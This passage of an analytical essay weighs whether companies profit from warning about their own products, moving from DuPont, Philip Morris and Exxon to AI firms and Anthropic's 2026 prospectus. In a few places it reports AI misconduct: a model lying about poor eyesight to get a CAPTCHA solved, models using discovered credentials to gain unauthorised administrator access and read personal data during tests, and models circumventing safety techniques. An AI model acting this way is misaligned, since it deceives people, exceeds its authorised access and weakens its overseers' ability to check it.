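DuPont had a good deal to gain. CFCs had earned it little since the late 1970s, and it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. The substitutes were also hard to make, so small producers would struggle to compete. But nobody would pay the higher price while CFCs remained on sale, so the new market depended on government regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont backed regulation because it expected to win the market that regulation would create.

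Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejects much of this story in a reply that Grist (2011) published. By his account, DuPont had done no research on substitutes between about 1980 and 1986, and it told the government in 1986 what it had said in 1979: substitutes were possible in principle, but expensive and years away. The important technical advances came from 1988 onwards, and the threat of regulation had caused them. He thinks that industry's cautious support for limits in 1986 was a response to the science and had nothing to do with having substitutes ready. He also traces the rumour of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. (Maxwell co-wrote an article on the British response in the same journal that year, so Parson probably means his work.)

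The two accounts are closer than they look. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's progress on substitutes by 1986 as "limited", and Parson does not deny that a large company with a strong research department could expect to do well in a new market. They disagree about what motivated the executives. DuPont's witness told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. That could well be true, but it would prove little, because the company had already been preparing to move to substitutes for two years.

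The evidence that CFCs destroy ozone did not depend on DuPont's profits. In 1987 research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and found chlorine monoxide, strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. The Protocol has since halted 99% of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

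Anyone who had discounted DuPont's statements as alarm raised for profit would also have adjusted in the wrong direction, because the company's position lagged behind the evidence until March 1988. It asked for a freeze when governments were considering deep cuts, and it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition when the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. But DuPont's interests did affect what it emphasised. After committing to substitutes, it stopped stressing scientific uncertainty and began stressing the risks of delay.

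The plan did not work out perfectly for DuPont either. Electronics companies switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs. It also limited some of the substitutes because they too damaged ozone.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, is the largest cigarette company in the United States. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate tobacco. Philip Morris and four competitors sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency this power. Shortly after winning, Philip Morris began campaigning for Congress to give the FDA that power.

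Historians usually have to guess at a company's reasons for such a change, but a 1998 legal settlement had made Philip Morris's internal documents public. In *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone analysed about 3,000 of these documents and found that the company mainly wanted to repair its reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. In a poll the company commissioned in 2001, the proportion of people with an unfavourable view of it fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. The company also thought that some regulation was inevitable and that it would get better terms from the Republican Congress of the day than from a later Democratic one.

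The company opposed letting the FDA remove all nicotine from cigarettes or make them taste bad. When its chief lobbyist learned that a draft bill would repeal a clause protecting manufacturers from certain lawsuits, he told Senate staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill. The company also tested ways to explain its change of mind to the public. Focus groups found business reasons more believable than moral ones, so it talked about stability and predictability.

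Competitors opposed the campaign, which privately pleased Philip Morris. One of its lawyers told a congressman that their opposition would keep the bill from looking "pro-tobacco". An observer who took the competitors' anger as proof that the bill was tough would have reached the conclusion Philip Morris hoped for.

The competitors complained that the bill would protect the market leader. By 2007 some people were calling it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", Oneindia (2007) reported, and an analyst said that smaller companies did not want market shares frozen while Camel had 10%. A spokeswoman for Reynolds American, which makes Camel, later told CSP Daily News that fewer people smoke every year, so a cigarette company can grow only by taking customers from another. Restricting advertising makes it harder to persuade smokers to switch, which benefits the market leader. Lorillard, another rival,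 said the bill would create a monopoly by "locking in the huge market share of our largest competitor".

Congress passed the law in June 2009 by large majorities. It allowed the FDA to reduce nicotine but not to eliminate it or ban cigarettes. Products on sale on 15 February 2007 could stay on the market without approval, while most new ones needed it. But the law banned descriptions such as "light" and required large pictorial warnings, both of which Philip Morris had resisted in 2001. In September, Reynolds, Lorillard and other manufacturers sued to overturn parts of the law.

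People could know that smoking kills without trusting Philip Morris. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and by 2009 government scientists attributed more than 400,000 American deaths a year to tobacco. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) adds that the Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, called for stronger federal regulation in 2007.

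Public health experts disagreed about the law. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the main cancer, heart and lung charities supported it. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argued that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve companies' existing market positions. They also worried that cigarette makers would use the label "FDA regulated" to look respectable and that the law would help shift legal responsibility for the harm from the companies to the government.

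Philip Morris's market share was consistent with its rivals' prediction. The company had 50.7% of the American cigarette market in 2008, according to Convenience Store News, and 50.9% in 2014, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PM USA’s cigarette volume down but share up* (2015). Marlboro's share rose from 41.6% to 43.8%. The law may have locked in the leader's share, but a law with no effect might have produced the same figures, because the share had barely moved in 2008 either. There has been no monopoly. Discount brands from outside the three largest manufacturers have 16% of the market, according to *Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026) from Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA. Lorillard, which also had a commercial interest, seems to have exaggerated.

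### Concealment is more common

DuPont and Philip Morris both conceded a danger after outsiders had established it. Many companies resist for much longer, and Philip Morris itself had resisted for decades. In May 2009 a federal appeals court upheld a racketeering ruling against Philip Morris and other tobacco companies, and found that they had made false statements "with intent to deceive". *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an internal memo from the industry's trade association that gives one reason: the companies could not defend smoking as a free choice in court if the smoker was addicted.

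The oil company Exxon is another well-documented example. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes checked forecasts that the company's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the method of comparison, 63–83% of the forecasts accurately predicted the warming that followed. Supran and Oreskes had earlier compared the company's documents with its editorial-style advertisements, mostly in the *New York Times*. About 80% of the internal documents that took a position acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans, while about 80% of the advertisements that took one expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public.

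In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) uses this history to argue that AI companies are doing something "radically new". Tobacco executives met in a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research. The nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. AI executives, by contrast, announce that their products might end civilisation, and he thinks they do so to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

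He is right that this is unusual. Arms manufacturers advertise how destructive their products are, but their customers are paying for destruction. It is hard to find another industry whose leaders said, before outsiders had proved it, that their own product might kill its users and everyone else.

His explanation is weaker. His main evidence is that executives who called for a moratorium in 2023 did not observe one, and that European politicians later adopted their language and weakened the AI Act. This is consistent with a plan to distract, but also with sincere people who would not stop unless their competitors did. A March 2026 court case mentioned in his article may be more revealing. Experts for Meta and YouTube argued that there was too little evidence to blame their products for addiction. Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, both build advanced AI, so technology companies still deny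 harms for which someone could sue them today. A warning about the next decade carries much less legal risk, which may be one reason AI companies give such warnings more freely than tobacco companies did.

### People who profit from accusations

Activist short sellers are a closer parallel to AI companies suspected of making money from alarm. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. An activist short seller also publishes an accusation against the company and makes money if other investors believe it.

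Some of these accusations have been right. In June 2011 the research firm Muddy Waters, which had bet against the Chinese forestry company Sino-Forest, accused it of fraud. Sino-Forest sought protection from its creditors the next year, and in 2017 Canadian regulators found that it had defrauded investors.

Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou's *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010) examined a large sample of companies that American regulators had penalised for misstating their accounts. Bets against these companies had been rising for 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and had risen most in the worst cases. This is good evidence that short sellers can detect fraud, but most of them were trading without publicising their views, so it does not show how honest short sellers are when they publish.

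Joshua Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, studied 1,720 attacks published under pseudonyms against medium and large companies. Share prices tended to fall after an attack and then recover sharply, which suggests that many of the accusations were misleading. Mitts found that authors who lost the market's trust could switch to a new pseudonym.

A short seller with a known name can't switch to a new one after a wrong report, and investors will remember the mistake. AI companies can't easily change their names either. But an accusation of accounting fraud is usually proved right or wrong within a few years, and the accuser normally publishes documents that investors can check. A company that warns of a disaster at some unspecified time, and keeps its evidence private, risks much less of its reputation.

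### Two profitable alarms that were exaggerated

In the late 1880s, Thomas Edison's company, which sold direct-current electric lighting, was losing customers to George Westinghouse. Westinghouse used alternating current, which could travel much further because it used high voltages. Edison's company published a pamphlet in 1888 warning that alternating current was dangerous, and the next year Edison wrote in the *North American Review* that he would like to prohibit it entirely.

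Edison was right that the danger was real. Overhead wires were killing people in New York, including John Feeks, a lineman who died in front of a crowd in October 1889. But Edison was wrong to argue that putting high-voltage wires underground would not make them safe. Better insulation and safety rules made alternating current safe enough to become the standard almost everywhere. In 1892 Edison's own company merged into General Electric, which sold alternating-current equipment.

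In January 1990, DuPont testified that moving the end of CFC production up to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects failed predictions about regulation. By 1991 DuPont executives were encouraging the government to speed up the phaseout, and President George Bush then set a deadline of the end of 1995. The cost of substitutes turned out not to be a major problem, because the chemical made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

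In both cases a company exaggerated the danger of something that threatened its business. AI companies are warning about their own product, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, Edison's campaign shows that a profitable warning can start from real deaths and overstate how hard the danger is to control. Confirming that the accidents happened was therefore not enough to show that his warnings were reliable.

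### How large is the bias?

Individual cases can't show how much a financial interest usually distorts what companies report. Medicine has the best measurements, because thousands of studies test similar products with and without the manufacturer's money. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed this evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical research. The review combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them.

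The review reports the difference as a *risk ratio*, the rate among industry-sponsored studies divided by the rate among the others. The ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) for results showing that the product worked, and 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) for favourable overall conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

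Poor technique does not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83). Companies can also influence a result in ways these checks may miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. Part of the gap may be innocent, if companies tend to pay for trials of the products most likely to succeed.

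A ratio of 1.27 can make a favourable study much weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all new drugs work, and that independent studies are favourable for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable independent study then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and should raise a reader's belief that the drug works from 50% to 80%. Independent studies are favourable half the time, so with a ratio of 1.27, sponsored ones would be favourable about 64% of the time. In the worst case, all the extra favourable results come from drugs that don't work. Sponsored studies would then be favourable for about 47% of those drugs, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.7, and the reader's belief should rise only to about 63%.

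These figures come from the drug industry, where regulators examine the evidence before a product goes on sale and companies have to register many of their trials in advance. AI companies work under much looser rules, so the bias in their reports could well be larger. It could also run in either direction, because an AI company may want a model to look powerful to customers and safe to regulators, whereas a drug company wants its product to look both effective and safe to everybody.

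### Independent measurement

For both ozone and tobacco, people with no stake in the companies had measured the danger before the companies supported regulation, and they did not need the companies' permission. DuPont could not stop an aircraft from sampling the stratosphere, and Philip Morris could not stop epidemiologists from comparing the death rates of smokers and non-smokers. But an AI company can refuse to let outsiders test an unreleased model. The outside access that Amodei offered in September would bring AI closer to the earlier cases if the evaluators can also publish results the company dislikes.

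Confirming a danger can also take years. Flights confirmed Molina and Rowland's hypothesis thirteen years after they proposed it, and CFCs did not change in that time. An AI company may replace a model within months, so a slow, careful study may describe a product that nobody uses any more.

Measurement also helps more with present dangers than with future ones. Between 1980 and 1985, the best independent forecasts of ozone loss fell from 16% to 2–4%. Then the ozone hole appeared, which no forecast had included. The scientists had no products to sell and made their reassuring estimates honestly, but those estimates proved the most misleading.

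DuPont could accept a ban on its product because it expected to sell the replacement, but Philip Morris wanted to keep selling cigarettes and supported a law that prevented the FDA from banning them. AI companies are more like Philip Morris in this respect, since Amodei asks for rules and rejects a halt. With tobacco, the company's interest was easiest to see in particular clauses, such as those that exempted products already on sale or protected manufacturers from lawsuits. Readers can check an AI bill for similar clauses whether or not they believe the warnings that accompany it.

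## Does calling a model dangerous pay?

How far a listener should discount a company's warning depends on what the company gains by giving it. According to the *sales theory*, a warning works as an advertisement because buyers assume that a model capable of great harm must be worth buying. According to the *distraction theory*, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms that AI already does, some of which the companies might have to pay for. Autumn 2026 was a good time to check both theories because Anthropic had to describe its own dangers to people about to buy its shares.

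### Danger as advertising

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the best case for the sales theory. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real. But he argues that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could kill everyone. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, so Coxon and Amodei's sincerity doesn't refute his argument.

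In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave the name *criti-hype* to a related habit, found mainly among academics and journalists, of believing a company's inflated claims and turning its promises into threats. For example, a critic who says that an app controls people's minds agrees with the app's advertisers about what it can do. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the term to talk of AI doom, although in this case the companies themselves make both the promises and the warnings.

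For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a 2023 model, described how the model persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites, by pretending to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions from the researchers guiding the model. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has since retold the story to large audiences. No law obliged OpenAI to publish it, and the article suggests that such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission made the model sound more independent than it was, but it is unknown whether OpenAI intended that effect or sold any subscriptions because of it.

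Claims of danger should appeal to some audiences more than others. A bank's head of security may want the model that hacks best, and for her a frightening claim about its capabilities is close to a product specification. Ordinary users seem to be different. Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. Advertising danger would have cost the companies no more per second of airtime, so they evidently don't think it sells subscriptions.

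Warnings may also help with hiring. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that talk of extinction was an unusually cheap way for Anthropic to set itself apart from rivals, and that its reputation for safety attracted Coxon. If so, that reputation later made his resignation much more newsworthy.

The theory that AI companies call their models dangerous to help sell them explains warnings about capability better than warnings about disobedience. A customer might pay for a model that can break into almost any network, but few would pay extra for one that sometimes hides its actions from its developer or resorts to blackmail. A sceptic who accepts the theory should therefore discount claims about what a model can do more heavily than claims that it disobeys.

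Other critics say the companies should stop issuing these warnings. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls them "doom trolling" and wants AI companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, who explain the benefits, justify the costs and affirm that they don't intend to destroy anything. But such manufacturers also print warnings on ladders and medicines. The comparison works only if the danger is imaginary, and Newport, a computer scientist, mostly offers his professional assurance that it is.

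### Do investors respond?

The journal *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that talk of doomsday helps technology companies by encouraging investment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found no evidence of this in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction became much more common. But they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush of development then alarmed people. That is plausible, though they don't test it. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he has a stake in the argument too.

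The timing of a warning is also weak evidence of a commercial motive. Amodei's September essay appeared about two months before Anthropic sold shares, but AI companies have been raising money almost continuously since 2023, so nearly any warning would have come shortly before some company's funding round.

The share sale went ahead. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81.3 billion in total. About $79.4 billion of that was for the company and the rest for existing shareholders. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the price was above Anthropic's proposed range and that no company had ever raised more in the initial stage of a listing. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) describes strong investor demand.

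A published warning about human extinction did not prevent the largest share sale in history. It is much harder to tell whether the warning helped, because nobody offered the same shares without it. Investors may have taken the danger as a sign that Anthropic's models are powerful, skipped the warning, or looked mainly at the company's revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts that revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% from the previous quarter.

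Extinction is also a strange risk to price. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised this problem before the company's lawyers published their answer. If everyone dies, shares in Walmart become worthless too, so an investor choosing between Walmart and Anthropic can ignore the possibility. A smaller disaster matters more to her choice. If hijacked computers did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, the claims could bankrupt Anthropic but not Walmart. An investor could therefore believe everything Amodei says about extinction and still pay $83. It would be odder to pay that much while expecting the internet takeover he warns about to happen within a year.

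There is little direct evidence on any of this. Economists would normally look at how a company's share price moves in the hours after each warning, but Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November, and OpenAI has not listed. Researchers could test the effect on customers by offering the same product to some buyers with a warning and to others without one, but no such study seems to have been published.

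### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *prospectus*, the document that describes a share offering to possible buyers, became public on 26 October 2026. It is a good test of the sales theory because it was written for investors, and American law lets people who lose money on newly issued shares sue if the prospectus misstates or omits an important fact.

The news reports *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quote the main warnings. Mowshowitz summarises the company's strategy. The table compares these accounts with Amodei's September essay.

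| Subject | Amodei's essay | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | A swarm of agents takes over the internet | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Timing | Possible within 6–12 months | No date in the passages that Nolan and Mills quote |
| AI that helps build its successors | A reason to slow down | The core of the business plan, according to Mowshowitz |
| Slowing down | Companies should agree to do it | Anthropic will not do it alone, according to Mowshowitz |

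The outcome Anthropic named to investors is worse than the one in the essay, but much vaguer. The third row is more striking. In September, Amodei gave recursive self-improvement as a reason to slow down. Six weeks later, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. The two statements are consistent, since a company can fear a race and still want to win it. But people who read only one of them would get very different ideas of the company, depending on which they read.

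Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem, and understated how much it was willing to give up for safety. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Mills read the same document and called its warnings the wildest in the history of such filings. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz was comparing the document with what Anthropic's own staff say, while Mills was comparing it with other prospectuses.

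The usual reply is that risk sections are boilerplate, in which companies list every conceivable danger so that investors can't later say they weren't warned. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, who says companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's list runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, but the list from Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker not known as a threat to humanity, runs to 50,400.

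This reply is largely right about the sentence on extinction. Amodei had talked about the subject for years, so any competent lawyer would have insisted on including the sentence. If a sincere company would include it 99 times in 100 and a cynical one 95 times, the likelihood ratio is 1.04, and an investor learns almost nothing from it about what the executives believe.

It doesn't fully explain the muted tone, though. If the purpose is protection, a plain and vivid warning works better than a vague one, so somebody at Anthropic had a reason to hold back. They may have worried that frank language would put buyers off, which is the opposite of what the sales theory predicts, or that opponents could quote it in court. Serazio could answer that Anthropic had no need to advertise its power in October because newspapers had already done so for free in September. Even so, if bankers thought danger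 raised the price, they would probably have wanted more about it in the main sales document.

The most informative passages describe past events, which a company has to report carefully because presenting them as mere possibilities can mislead investors. Mills reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (Veiga, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed three such models in July.

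Anthropic also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It said the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well it had aligned them "may decline as a result". These statements deserve more weight than the sentence about extinction, which newspapers understandably led with. They are much easier to check than a forecast of catastrophe, and Anthropic could face serious consequences if they turned out to be false.

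### Does talk of extinction distract?

In the more serious version of the distraction theory, critics argue that long-term warnings divert institutions with limited time and staff. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a regulator can hire only so many investigators. If executives persuade politicians that the main danger lies in future models, the politicians may write laws for those models and neglect people whom today's systems harm. Those people can sue now, so the companies would have a clear motive to draw attention to future models instead.

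Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of extinction distracts from the real harms of AI. Such talk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, and steer public discussion and legislation towards future risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives are prominent in the debate but not alone in it, since academics, politicians and philanthropists have signed the same statements. They add that more investment in AI could fund work on present harms as well as future ones.

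The charge has respectable supporters. *Nature*'s editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and discusses. Sarah Shoker is another supporter; ABC News carried her complaint about neglected military uses. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that campaigns on automated decisions, holds a milder view. Writing on its behalf in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions of either kind weaken the case for holding companies responsible.

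#### The experiments

The best evidence on the public comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

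Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about extinction, five about present harms, five about the benefits of AI, or no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a consistent *New York Times* style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the May and June studies, the researchers also asked how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

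The table gives the effect of reading about extinction, compared with reading nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. The *P* values in brackets are corrected for this, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 in February (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
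| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 in February (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 in May (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 in May (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading about extinction made people more worried about extinction. On most measures it did not make them less worried about immediate harm, and in February it made them slightly more worried. Only the May result in the last row fits the distraction theory, and it did not recur in the larger June study. Every group in the June study rated immediate harm from AI as more likely than existential harm, and rated AI as more capable of causing it.

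That is good evidence against the simple version of the theory, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants read five headlines once and could rate both extinction and biased algorithms as highly worrying, while a legislator with limited time has to choose which to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

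To find out whether the warnings draw attention and money away from other AI problems, someone would have to count hearings, newspaper pages, grants and regulators' staff before and after the warnings, and then estimate how that time, space and money would otherwise have been used. A committee that spends an hour on extinction might otherwise have spent it on tax policy rather than on biased algorithms.

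Another survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A company that wanted to avoid public pressure might therefore prefer to talk about extinction, which frightens people without making them do much. But the same result makes it harder to believe that talk of extinction is powerful enough to displace every other issue.

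Anthropic's prospectus offers a little evidence on which harms the company prefers to discuss. Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University who helped compile a register of 103 AI risks, complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company counted harms only where they might become costs to Anthropic. The filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. Chakravorti wants a second document covering harms to the public.

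But a prospectus exists to inform investors, so its focus on them is unsurprising. Anthropic also did not cause some of the harms he says are missing, such as a Dutch algorithm that wrongly flagged people for fraud and the distressing work that contractors in Kenya did labelling toxic content for OpenAI. Anthropic did list job losses and cyberattacks that criminals have already carried out with AI, which weakens the suggestion that it was hiding present harms behind future ones.

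### What do warnings cost?

In the same prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation". Seventeen days later, on 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal. They sought to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

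A warning can help a plaintiff show that a company knew about a danger. But staying silent is also a legal risk, because courts hold manufacturers liable for failing to warn about dangers they know of. The warnings may therefore have changed the kind of lawsuit that AI companies face more than the number of lawsuits. Investors do not seem to have expected this lawsuit to succeed, since six days later they paid more than Anthropic had originally asked.

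Warnings can also make insurance more expensive. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate." Insurers would worry about the danger even if Anthropic said nothing, but they are unlikely to ignore such a statement when they set its premiums.

The political drawbacks are easier to see. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic had already experienced some of this after it refused in February to allow the government every lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump said he had ordered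 federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or buy from someone else, however the case ended.

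Anthropic incurred this loss because it refused certain uses of its models, not because it predicted catastrophe, so the example gives critics of the sales theory only limited support. It shows that the company will sometimes lose business over a principle, but not that Amodei's essays lose money. A public fight with the Pentagon may even have pleased some customers.

### Costly signals

A cost makes a company's warning more believable only if the act that incurs it is a *costly signal*. This means that a company that disbelieved the warning would lose more than it gained by acting, while one that believed it would still find the act worthwhile. The company must also have expected the cost when it acted, because a loss it didn't foresee is not evidence of sincerity.

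Suppose a company is deciding whether to delay a new model by six weeks for extra safety work. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would raise revenue at that level by 10% (an invented figure, like the others in this example), the delay would cost about $775 million. Suppose also that a reputation for caution is worth $500 million because it makes hiring easier and regulators friendlier.

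A company that thinks its model is harmless would lose $275 million on balance by delaying, so it releases the model on time. A company that believes the extra work will cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point expects to save a further $500 million, so delaying leaves it $225 million better off. Observers can therefore infer that a company that delays believes in the danger.

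The inference fails if the reputation is worth $1 billion, because both companies would then delay. It also fails if the delay costs less than it seems to. Suppose the company needed four of the six weeks anyway to finish a data centre. The delay would then cost about $260 million, and even a company that didn't believe its model was dangerous would pay that for $500 million of goodwill. Anyone using a delay as evidence therefore has to check whether the company had an ordinary commercial reason for it.

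Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They distinguished four kinds of signal by how the cost arises. A company can *tie its hands* with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. *Sunk costs* come at the start and cannot be recovered. *Instalment costs* continue for as long as the company keeps a commitment. *Reducible costs* also come at the start, but the company can earn them back later.

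One example in the report Toner co-wrote was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a competitor had released something similar. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Sam Altman objected to the report because it compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival, which shows that people who judge such signals can have interests too.

#### Pausing training

Anthropic's original safety framework was a case of tying hands. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, a critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the framework "binds them to a mast". But the framework only implied a commitment to pause, and from the start it let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. In October 2024 the company replaced some numerical limits with looser descriptions, and SaferAI, a group that grades companies' risk management,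 lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

The article stresses that Anthropic was worth more at each step of the retreat. Its value was rising so quickly that it would have been worth more at almost any later date, which makes the pattern less damning. But Anthropic seems to have faced little penalty for breaking its promise. It had dropped its pledge to halt development by the time it sold shares, and investors paid a record sum anyway. A promise with an exit clause and no penalty for using it is a weak signal of what a company will do.

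The six-week delay that Amodei disclosed on 30 November is better evidence. He disclosed it after the share sale, so the delay can hardly have been a way to raise the share price. It also suggests that Anthropic will sometimes slow down briefly even when its rivals don't, which people would not have expected from Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

But part of the purpose of the six-week delay was to protect the model weights from theft. The weights are among Anthropic's most valuable possessions, so it would protect them even if it considered its models harmless. Time spent on alignment would be stronger evidence that Anthropic fears its models, although customers also want models that follow instructions. An outsider would need to know how Anthropic divided the six weeks between the two tasks to judge the delay.

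OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 is similarly ambiguous. Waiting could be expensive if investors lose interest in AI, but profitable if the company expects to look stronger in a year.

#### Withholding a model

A company that refuses to sell a finished model gives up immediate revenue, which looks like one of the clearest signals that it means its warning. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos to selected organisations in April is the best-known recent case. A company may also have ordinary reasons to limit a release. The model may be too expensive to run for everyone, and Mills notes that Anthropic has admitted to underestimating how much computing power it would need. A small group of large customers may also pay more, and scarcity attracts attention.

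These explanations lead to different predictions about when the company will widen access. If it lacked computing power, it should widen access once it has more. If it feared misuse, it should do so once it has better safeguards or defenders have repaired the flaws the model can exploit. A company could make its motive easier to judge by announcing in advance what would have to change before it widened access, and by letting outsiders confirm the change.

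#### Spending on safety

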